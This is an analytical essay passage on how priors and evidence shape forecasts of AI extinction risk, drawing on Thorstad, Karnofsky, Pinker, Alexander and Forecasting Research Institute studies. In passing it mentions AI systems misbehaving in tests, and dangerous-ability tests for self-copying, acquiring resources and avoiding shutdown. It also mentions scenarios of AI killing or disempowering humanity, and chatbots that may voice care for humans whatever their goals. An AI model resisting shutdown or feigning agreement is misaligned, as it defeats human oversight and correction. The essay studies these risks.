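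Thorstad points out how much growth this requires. If machine intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in seven and a half months, increases a thousandfold in just under eighteen months, and approaches infinity at eighteen. The growth also has to continue until machines exceed us in intelligence by as much as we exceed mice. Thorstad calls these claims extraordinary and asks for "correspondingly extraordinary evidence".

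In a footnote, Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, which is the Bayesian reading. He says that until strong evidence arrives, we should give the hypothesis a low credence "because of the extraordinary nature of its growth claims". By his definition, this means that the credence should be low because the prior is low. That is correct, but calling the claims extraordinary gives no reason for the low prior.

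Thorstad does give reasons to think the growth is improbable. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected it would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Ideas also become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, compared with fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that bottlenecks and physical limits would slow machines down too. But Thorstad lists the maxim as the first of five reasons for scepticism, and if the other four are what make the claim improbable, counting its extraordinariness as a separate reason counts them twice.

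A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, points instead to the history of economic growth. The world economy's growth has accelerated over thousands of years, and the commenter doesn't find it extraordinary to suppose that this will roughly continue. The commenter concedes that an economy is not an intelligence, but continued acceleration would make a large rise in machine intelligence unsurprising.

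Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, relies partly on the same record and admits its weaknesses. The record may show a few separate periods, each faster than the last, instead of steady acceleration. Growth has also been stable for two centuries, and the model that projects an explosion between 2043 and 2065 can't fully account for the industrial revolution. Thorstad and the commenter can both cite real history, and calling either view "extraordinary" doesn't help anyone choose between them.

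The commenter also points out that growth can speed up even while ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year, and each doubling also doubles the research that AI can do in a year. Ten doublings take less than four years if each needs one and a half times as much research as the one before, but 113 years if each needs three times as much. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so whether growth speeds up depends on how quickly they get harder.

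Other readers asked why the growth had to be sustained. The reply was that otherwise the result would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. One reader answered that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents, even if growth stops soon afterwards. On that view, Thorstad's argument against the claim that machines will exceed us as we exceed mice does not rule out the more modest claim that they will exceed us by enough to matter.

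### How heavy is the burden of proof?

Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, accepts the maxim but says that transformative AI within decades is less extraordinary than it seems. By transformative AI he means AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". He suggests that people who call a forecast "too wild" usually have in mind a comparison that makes it look improbable. If someone says their startup will be the next Google, for example, we compare it with all the other startups. When people name the comparison they are using, others can examine the prior behind their reaction.

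Karnofsky tries several starting points. One uses only how long and how hard people have tried to build human-level AI. Another uses the number of centuries that might have been the most important in history, as MacAskill did. The last column of the table shows the likelihood ratio needed to get from each starting point to Karnofsky's own 2021 estimate.

| Claim and comparison | Starting probability | His estimate | Ratio needed |
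|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2060, from effort so far | 13% | about 50% | 7 |
| Transformative AI by 2100, from effort so far | 20% | about 67% | 8 |
| Most important century, if a galaxy-wide civilisation probably begins within 1,000 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | 15–30% | 180–430 |
| Most important century, out of ten million | 1 in 10 million | 15–30% | 1.8–4.3 million |

In terms of the coins, the burden ranges from three heads in a row to about twenty-two. But the first two rows concern a different claim from the last two, and showing that the first claim is fairly ordinary does not make the second one ordinary. AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did and still leave bigger changes for later centuries. To get from the first claim to the second, Karnofsky adds that humans stop being the main force in world events and that whatever replaces them can build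 a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Each of these steps has a probability of at least 50%, and two thirds times a half times a half is about 17%.

Karnofsky also distrusts any way of reasoning that would reliably lead people in the most important century to conclude that they weren't living in it. Any low prior has this effect on the rare person for whom the claim is true. Fred is right to think he is probably healthy after one positive test, and so are the few people in his position who turn out to be ill. The reasoning is faulty only if further evidence could not change the conclusion. Karnofsky makes an exception for overwhelming evidence, but doubts that people will always have it when they need it. He may well be right, but that justifies taking precautions before being sure rather than raising the prior.

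Five years later, "within decades" has become the cautious forecast. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that in November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected an AI that could match the staff of an AI laboratory to arrive in 2027. The argument about which claim is extraordinary is now largely about what such machines would do.

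### Doom or safety?

In *Why the AI Safety Doomers are Still Lost*, David Shapiro (2025) calls "AI will probably kill everyone" an "extraordinary claim with a dearth of evidence". He says little about why its prior should be low. His closest remark is that nobody has a good record of predicting exactly how new technology will work. That is as much a reason to doubt confident predictions of safety as predictions of doom.

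Most of his essay is about the evidence. AI has advanced quickly without disaster, and Claude and ChatGPT say yes when asked whether they care about human life. But companies train chatbots to be agreeable, so an indifferent one would very probably give the same answer. If a caring system would say yes 99% of the time and an indifferent one 90%, the likelihood ratio is 1.1. The years without disaster are strong evidence against the prediction that a catastrophe would have happened by now, but hardly any evidence against the prediction that one will come only from much more capable systems.

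Shapiro discounts the experiments in which AI systems have misbehaved because researchers set them up artificially. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats similar incidents as warning signs, but says he would not believe that today's systems are *aligned* (that their goals match what people want) even if "everything seemed fine". Bayes' theorem constrains both positions. If misbehaviour in a test would make you more worried, good behaviour in the same test has to make you at least slightly less worried. Likewise, anyone who finds a chatbot's friendly answers reassuring has to be somewhat alarmed by hostile behaviour.

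The forum post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues that AI risk is the ordinary claim and "safe" AI the extreme one. Its premises are that AI keeps improving, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to align AI, resources are finite, and nobody could stop a machine more intelligent than us. A commenter replied that all rational people think their conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by this standard no claim would ever look extraordinary to the person making it.

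The same commenter preferred to go by popular opinion, arguing that most people think AI is dangerous, so the optimists hold the unusual view. Wennerberg also looks at popular opinion, but finds that hardly anyone outside a small community takes the predictions of apocalypse very seriously. Both could be right, because people can believe that AI has dangers without expecting it to kill everyone. But the number of people who believe a claim doesn't show how probable it is.

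There is a more serious case for treating safety as the claim that needs proof. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had published a proof or even a rigorous argument that people could control a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human. How strongly this counts against control depends on how likely such a proof would be if control were possible, and engineers build many reliable things without first proving that they can. If there was a 30% chance that somebody would have found a proof by 2020, the lack of one favours impossibility by only 1.4 to 1.

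Yampolskiy also sets a very high standard. He argues that the best we can hope for is "safer" AI, and that anything less than 100% safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. Perfect safety would be an extraordinary claim about almost anything, but a claim that the risk is below 1% need not be. Still, he identifies a real difference between superintelligence and particle colliders. Physicists who called the risk from colliders tiny could cite cosmic rays and neutron stars as evidence. Anyone who says the risk from superintelligence is equally tiny needs an argument of comparable strength, and Yampolskiy could not find one.

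Perhaps neither side should have the burden of proof. Without offering any proof, a sceptic can insist that superintelligence is out of reach this century until somebody builds one, and an enthusiast can just as well insist that it is within reach until somebody finds an insurmountable obstacle. Each claim is the denial of the other, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. If we judge both by the same standard, either claim can start with a probability above 50%, as long as whoever puts it there explains why.

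### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but stood by his view that most "doomer scenarios" are "preposterous", beginning with the machine that turns our bodies into paperclips. Like "extraordinary", "preposterous" expresses a low credence without giving a reason for it. Pinker had come closer to giving a reason in remarks that appear in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), where he complained that people who worry about AI add "one dubious assumption after another". A long chain of doubtful steps would indeed be improbable.

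*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) answers Pinker's argument that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander says his case needs only the common-sense fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argues that later models will be more intelligent still, and that although progress must level off some day, there is no compelling reason to expect it to stop just below human level.

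That last point concerns the prior. It works well against a sceptic who puts the ceiling conveniently close to AI's current level, but it gives no reason to put the ceiling far above human ability either. Alexander's other argument concerns the evidence. In 2022, AI models could not reliably add one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that making them larger would not fix such failures. Larger models did fix them, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Suppose each of three new generations had a 30% chance of improving as much as it did if Pinker was right, and a 90% chance if Alexander was right. The three improvements then favour Alexander's view by 27 to 1.

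This is strong evidence about what machines can do, but not about what they will do to us. Write S for superhuman AI and X for extinction caused by it. Then

P(X) = P(S) × P(X | S)

The probability that superhuman AI causes extinction is the probability that it is built multiplied by the probability that it causes extinction if built. Someone who gave the first a 20% chance and is now certain of it should multiply their probability of extinction by five, if the second is unchanged. Further AI successes at mathematics can't raise the first probability above 1, and they are little evidence about the second, which depends on whether people can control such machines.

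Pinker returned to the argument on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He begins with the end of "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped to write in 2025. In mid-2030 an AI releases a dozen biological weapons, lets them infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker discusses this under the heading "Really? Really?" and notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire by Hollis Robbins (2026), quotes him as calling such figures "moods with decimal points". The criticism is fair in that nobody has measured these probabilities, but the word "preposterous" also expresses a mood and is harder to check than a number.

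### One ending and many endings

The ending of "AI 2027" is extremely improbable, and Alexander can agree. Suppose extinction has a probability of 20%, and the story adds ten details, each with an even chance given the ones before it. The probability of the whole story is then about one in 5,000. Someone who finds the story incredible has therefore learned almost nothing about whether 20% is too high. A newspaper's report of the winning lottery numbers can outweigh the improbability of those numbers, but there are no reports from 2030, so no evidence supports the scenario's details. They only illustrate how the broad claim of extinction might come true.

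Wennerberg puts the same passage beside a statement by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris gives a "maybe 20%" chance that, within a year, AI will stop you from living normally because you are dead or enslaved, or because of collateral damage such as a major war. He joins these outcomes with "or", where the scenario in the passage uses "and", so each outcome he adds can only make his claim more probable. The one-year deadline does make his claim more demanding, and people who expect trouble later could reject his figure for that reason alone.

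The opposite mistake is to infer that disaster is likely because many disasters are possible. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* objects that optimists dismiss a handful of scenarios when "the space of AI ruin is vast". That space may be vast, but so is the space of outcomes without ruin, and counting possibilities does not show how probable any of them is. Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies ways AI might kill everyone and gives examples of each. Twenty such scenarios, if each had a probability of one in ten thousand, would have a combined probability of at most one in 500.

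The chance that any of the scenarios happens can't exceed the chance of something they all require. If they all need a machine capable of killing billions of people, and you give that a probability of 1%, then even a thousand scenarios can't bring the total above 1%. So it is more useful to argue about the common requirement than about paperclips or chemical sprays. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that he used to rely on an objection of this kind, that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. He now considers it one of the first arguments newcomers think of, all of which already have well-known answers, and says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk. Even if the objection were sound, it would not apply to people who used AI to kill.

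### Five stages and a 2.6% chance

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways we might survive. He put numbers on a chain of steps like the one Pinker complains about.

| Way of escaping | Chance that it works if the earlier ones fail | Probability of disaster so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
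| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% | 27% |
| Better methods align them | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| They can't kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max replies to this review and accuses it of what Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People who divide a prediction into stages tend to underestimate how much they would learn if the earlier stages went badly, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also give every stage a middling probability, so anything looks unlikely with enough stages.

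Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and said he had allowed for the earlier failures. If he did, multiplying is correct, but the result is sensitive to small differences in how he allowed for them. Max asks why alignment has two stages. Suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is easy and ordinary training works, and otherwise it is so hard that nothing works in time. The better methods then offer no extra protection, and the final figure is 8.6%. A reviewer who asked only once whether alignment would succeed, and answered 70%, would get the same figure.

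The 2.6% also covers only disasters caused by misaligned machines. Bentham's Bulldog separately gives an 8% probability to people misusing a superintelligence. If the two don't overlap, his probability for the broader claim is over 10%. Max adds that humans could lose power gradually, or in some way nobody has thought of.

Dividing a prediction into stages can exaggerate danger just as easily. In Max's example, you estimate humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. A cautious-sounding 99% for every year implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century. Adding years raises the estimated risk here, whereas adding stages lowers it in the review, because each stage there is another chance to escape.

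Bentham's Bulldog finds even a 2.6% risk appalling, and says you are much more likely to die from AI than in a car accident. Max thinks that non-experts who finish the book as pessimistic as its authors are probably making a mistake, because no single book on a wild and controversial topic should leave anyone extremely confident. He says the authors' confidence comes from many years of looking for solutions and failing to find any. That may be good evidence, but other people can judge how good only if they know what the authors tried and why it failed.

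## How much of the dispute over AI risk lies in starting credences?

People can disagree about AI risk because they started with different credences, because they interpret the evidence differently, or both. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment to find out why the two sides of the AI risk dispute disagreed so much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025.

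The experiment was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of forecasting short-run questions) and two experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other people who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

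The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap does not show how divided experts are in general.

### A factor of 208

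Raising someone's credence from 0.12% to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of about 208, slightly less than the ratio that eight heads in a row give for a two-headed coin over a fair one. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic's odds were multiplied by 1.2 and the median concerned participant's by 0.75. If both groups had updated on the same evidence and agreed on its strength, their odds could not have moved in opposite directions.

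These shifts are too small to support much of a theory. They are changes in group medians, and the sceptics' average estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited a development outside the project: politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

A factor of 208 is not large by the standards of extraordinary claims. When a stranger tells you his name, the likelihood ratio can be in the millions. The difficulty is finding evidence about AI whose strength both sides would agree on.

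### The gap depends on the question

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about less extreme outcomes and longer periods. The last column of the table shows the concerned group's odds divided by the sceptics' odds.

| Claim | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
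| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad, by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| The same, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 0.8 |

The sceptics mostly expected trouble from AI to come later than the concerned participants did, and to leave survivors. They did not think powerful AI was improbable or bound to turn out well. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Some sceptics argued that AI would need much better robots to gain physical power, or that people might build powerful AI and decide not to use it widely.

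Talking about a single prior for AI risk is therefore misleading. The 0.12% estimate combines judgements about timing, what goals AI systems will have, how hard it is to kill everybody and how society will respond. Someone could revise one of these a great deal without changing the others. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study agreed with the concerned group about most things, but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

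### What would change their minds by 2030?

If the two groups differed only in their starting credences, a given discovery would multiply everyone's odds by the same factor. The study offers a rough test of this, because participants said how various events before 2030 would change their estimates.

The best indicator Rosenberg and colleagues found for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In their example of a typical pair, Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, Blake would go up to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap. If they didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so on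 average the gap of 22.7 percentage points would shrink by about one point, or 5%.

A finding of dangerous abilities would multiply Yael's odds by about 1.5 and Blake's by 1.1. The group medians, however, show the sceptics moving more, from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's median would stay at 25%, partly because some of its members thought it would be a good sign if tests caught such abilities in time.

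Other questions produced larger differences. Both groups gave a 5% chance to experts agreeing by 2030 on a theoretical solution to AI alignment. Such agreement would reduce the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%, dividing the odds by about 16, but wouldn't change the median sceptic's. Participants also disagreed about whether some evidence should raise or lower concern. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would be more worried about catastrophe, eight would be less worried and four would be unmoved. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near.

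So the groups disagree about likelihoods as well as priors, but these answers are not very stable. In quick forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two AI disasters with growing death tolls would raise the probability of existential catastrophe to 37%. When the group spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, which was below the group's starting estimate.

To be consistent, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, so the sceptics' small expected changes are not a sign of stubbornness either.

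### Slow change or a smarter species

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics and the concerned group both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so they thought its sudden end would be extraordinary. The concerned group started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans reached them, so this group thought it would be extraordinary for humans to survive alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves.

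Each assumption works as a prior, but it also summarises evidence that people can dispute. Blake argued that a superior species does not necessarily exterminate an inferior one, since nobody has tried to hunt down every last cockroach. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared. The sceptics knew that major changes sometimes happen quickly.

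The groups also disagreed about how far to trust long theoretical arguments. A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while her own side listed the things that must go right for it to survive. If four things must go wrong and each has an 18% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 0.1%. If four things must go right and each has a 93% chance, the risk is about 25%. Both lists can sound reasonable, and neither method is wrong in itself.

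Differences in how much people trust arguments for AI catastrophe could account for the whole gap between an estimate of 0.12% and one of 20%. Suppose two people both start at 0.12% and then hear the same persuasive argument for catastrophe. One thinks that a clever person could produce an equally persuasive argument whether or not the conclusion was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.12%. The other thinks that such an argument would nearly always exist for a true conclusion but only about once in 208 times for a false one, so the likelihood ratio is about 208 and the estimate rises to 20%.

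The study cannot measure exactly how much of the dispute lies in starting credences. Participants gave their first estimates in 2023, in some cases after years of hearing about AI, so those estimates already combined older priors with judgements about the evidence. The conditional forecasts show that different likelihoods contribute to the dispute, but nobody recorded what participants thought before they heard any of the arguments.

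### Whom to believe

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main problem. At the end of the project, each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as that group did, but did not find them convincing.

For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. If the typical superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of catastrophe, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

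This could be social pressure or good reasoning. If people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something important. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same priors cannot disagree once their credences are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and that the theorem also requires each person to know that the other is rational. The sceptics and the concerned group did not trust each other's reasoning, so they could have gone on disagreeing even with identical priors.

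Adversarial collaborations in other fields do not always settle disputes either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% of the answers were that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

### What has happened since

The institute had already seen a similar stalemate on a larger scale in 2022, when it held a forecasting tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side substantially changed the other's views in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

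*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, scores 38 of the tournament's resolved short-run questions and finds that experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

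On the Olympiad and three other AI tests, the experts gave the actual results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts, but multiplying is valid only if the results were independent, and one surge in language models could have produced all four. Across all the questions scored so far, the two groups were about equally accurate.

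Accuracy on these questions also had no clear relation to views about long-run risk, so the scoring gives little reason to prefer either side's estimate of catastrophe. Faster progress should probably worry the sceptics somewhat, because part of their case was that 2100 is too soon. But they already thought it 90% likely that AI would outperform people at most mental work by then, so becoming certain of this would raise their estimate by only about a tenth if nothing else changed.

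The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel shows how much the speed of AI progress matters to experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated, under different scenarios for AI progress, how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

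| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2023, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is much less extreme than an existential catastrophe. But optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress makes disaster more likely, since it leaves less time to adapt. The estimated risk by 2100 is about five times as high in the rapid-progress scenario as in the other, a far smaller gap than the one between the groups in 2023.

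People who are new to the subject may change their estimates more readily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard event where Nate Soares presented his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by 1.3.

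Nine of the fifteen people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This is what you would expect if the arguments were new evidence for the first group and old evidence for the second. But the audience had chosen to attend, they answered on the assumption that AI companies would face little outside interference, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which is evidence that the audience's estimates tended to rise rather than shift equally often in either direction, but doesn't measure how dangerous AI is.

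Stated probabilities can also depend on the format in which people give them. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers discuss a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect experienced forecasters less. Even so, the survey result is a reason not to treat every stated percentage as a considered prior.

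### Agreeing on tests and ranges

People who disagree about the risk can still agree on what to watch for, but the 2023 groups' favourite indicators hardly overlapped, so a useful list would need some from each side. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know whether AI would seek power and whether anybody would develop technology capable of killing everyone.

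The wording of a forecasting question matters too. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the company had already released the models. Without a precise definition, each side might have claimed to be right.

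Indicators cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main weakness of current risk analysis, and proposes developing scenarios systematically before assigning probabilities to them. This could produce better indicators, though it won't show a sceptic how probable the scenarios are.

Another proposal is to stop asking for a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen. You have evidence for a star on one side in six, which he calls your *belief*. Up to four sides in six could have a star, which he calls its *plausibility*. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is one in three.

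Lohn applies this to the 2023 estimates of catastrophe, 0.1% from the sceptics and 25% from the concerned group. Both groups could give catastrophe the same weight, 0.05%. The sceptics might have strong evidence against it, weighted at 49.95%, and regard the remaining 50% as unknown. The concerned group might have hardly any evidence against it, weighted at 0.15%, and regard 99.8% as unknown. Dividing the weight for catastrophe by the total weight for and against it gives 0.1% in the first case and 25% in the second. The dispute would then be about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is.

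Nobody asked the participants for these extra numbers, so this is only one possible reading. It also requires the concerned group to get 25% from 0.2% of the relevant information by assuming that the rest resembles it. Lohn admits that experts' figures for belief and plausibility could be as unreliable as their probabilities, and that different rules for combining them can give different answers. His extra questions are still worth asking, because "I have good evidence that this won't happen" and "I have no idea" call for different research.

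### Measures that make sense at both 1% and 25%

One sceptic in the 2023 study said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". If so, some policies could be justified at any starting credence in that range.

Suppose a measure would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. Its expected benefit, counting only the eight billion people alive today, is as follows.

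| Probability of extinction without the measure | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 25% | 200 million |
| 1% | 8 million |
| 0.12% | about 1 million |
| One in a billion | fewer than one |

An inexpensive measure, such as one that only requires companies to test their models and report the results, is worth having at a probability of 25%, 1% or even 0.12%. But one sceptic began the study at one in a billion. Hardly any measure would be worth its cost at that probability, so no policy is justified under every prior that somebody might hold.

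The sceptic's remark is also wrong about measures that do serious harm. Suppose the measure would delay new medicines and cause 20 million deaths. It would be clearly justified if the risk were 25% but not if it were 1%, and its expected benefit would equal its harm at 2.5%. So anyone who proposes to halt AI development for years can't avoid the argument about probabilities by saying that any serious risk is too high.

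Agreement also requires both sides to believe that a measure would work. In the 2023 study, the median participant in each group said that a US law requiring tests before deployment would leave their estimate of the risk of catastrophe unchanged. Most participants seem to have treated such events as signs of what the world would be like in 2030, and a government might pass the law because AI had become more dangerous, so the result doesn't show that they thought testing was useless. To find out whether a policy is prior-robust, you would have to ask each side how much the policy itself would reduce the risk and what they think it would cost.
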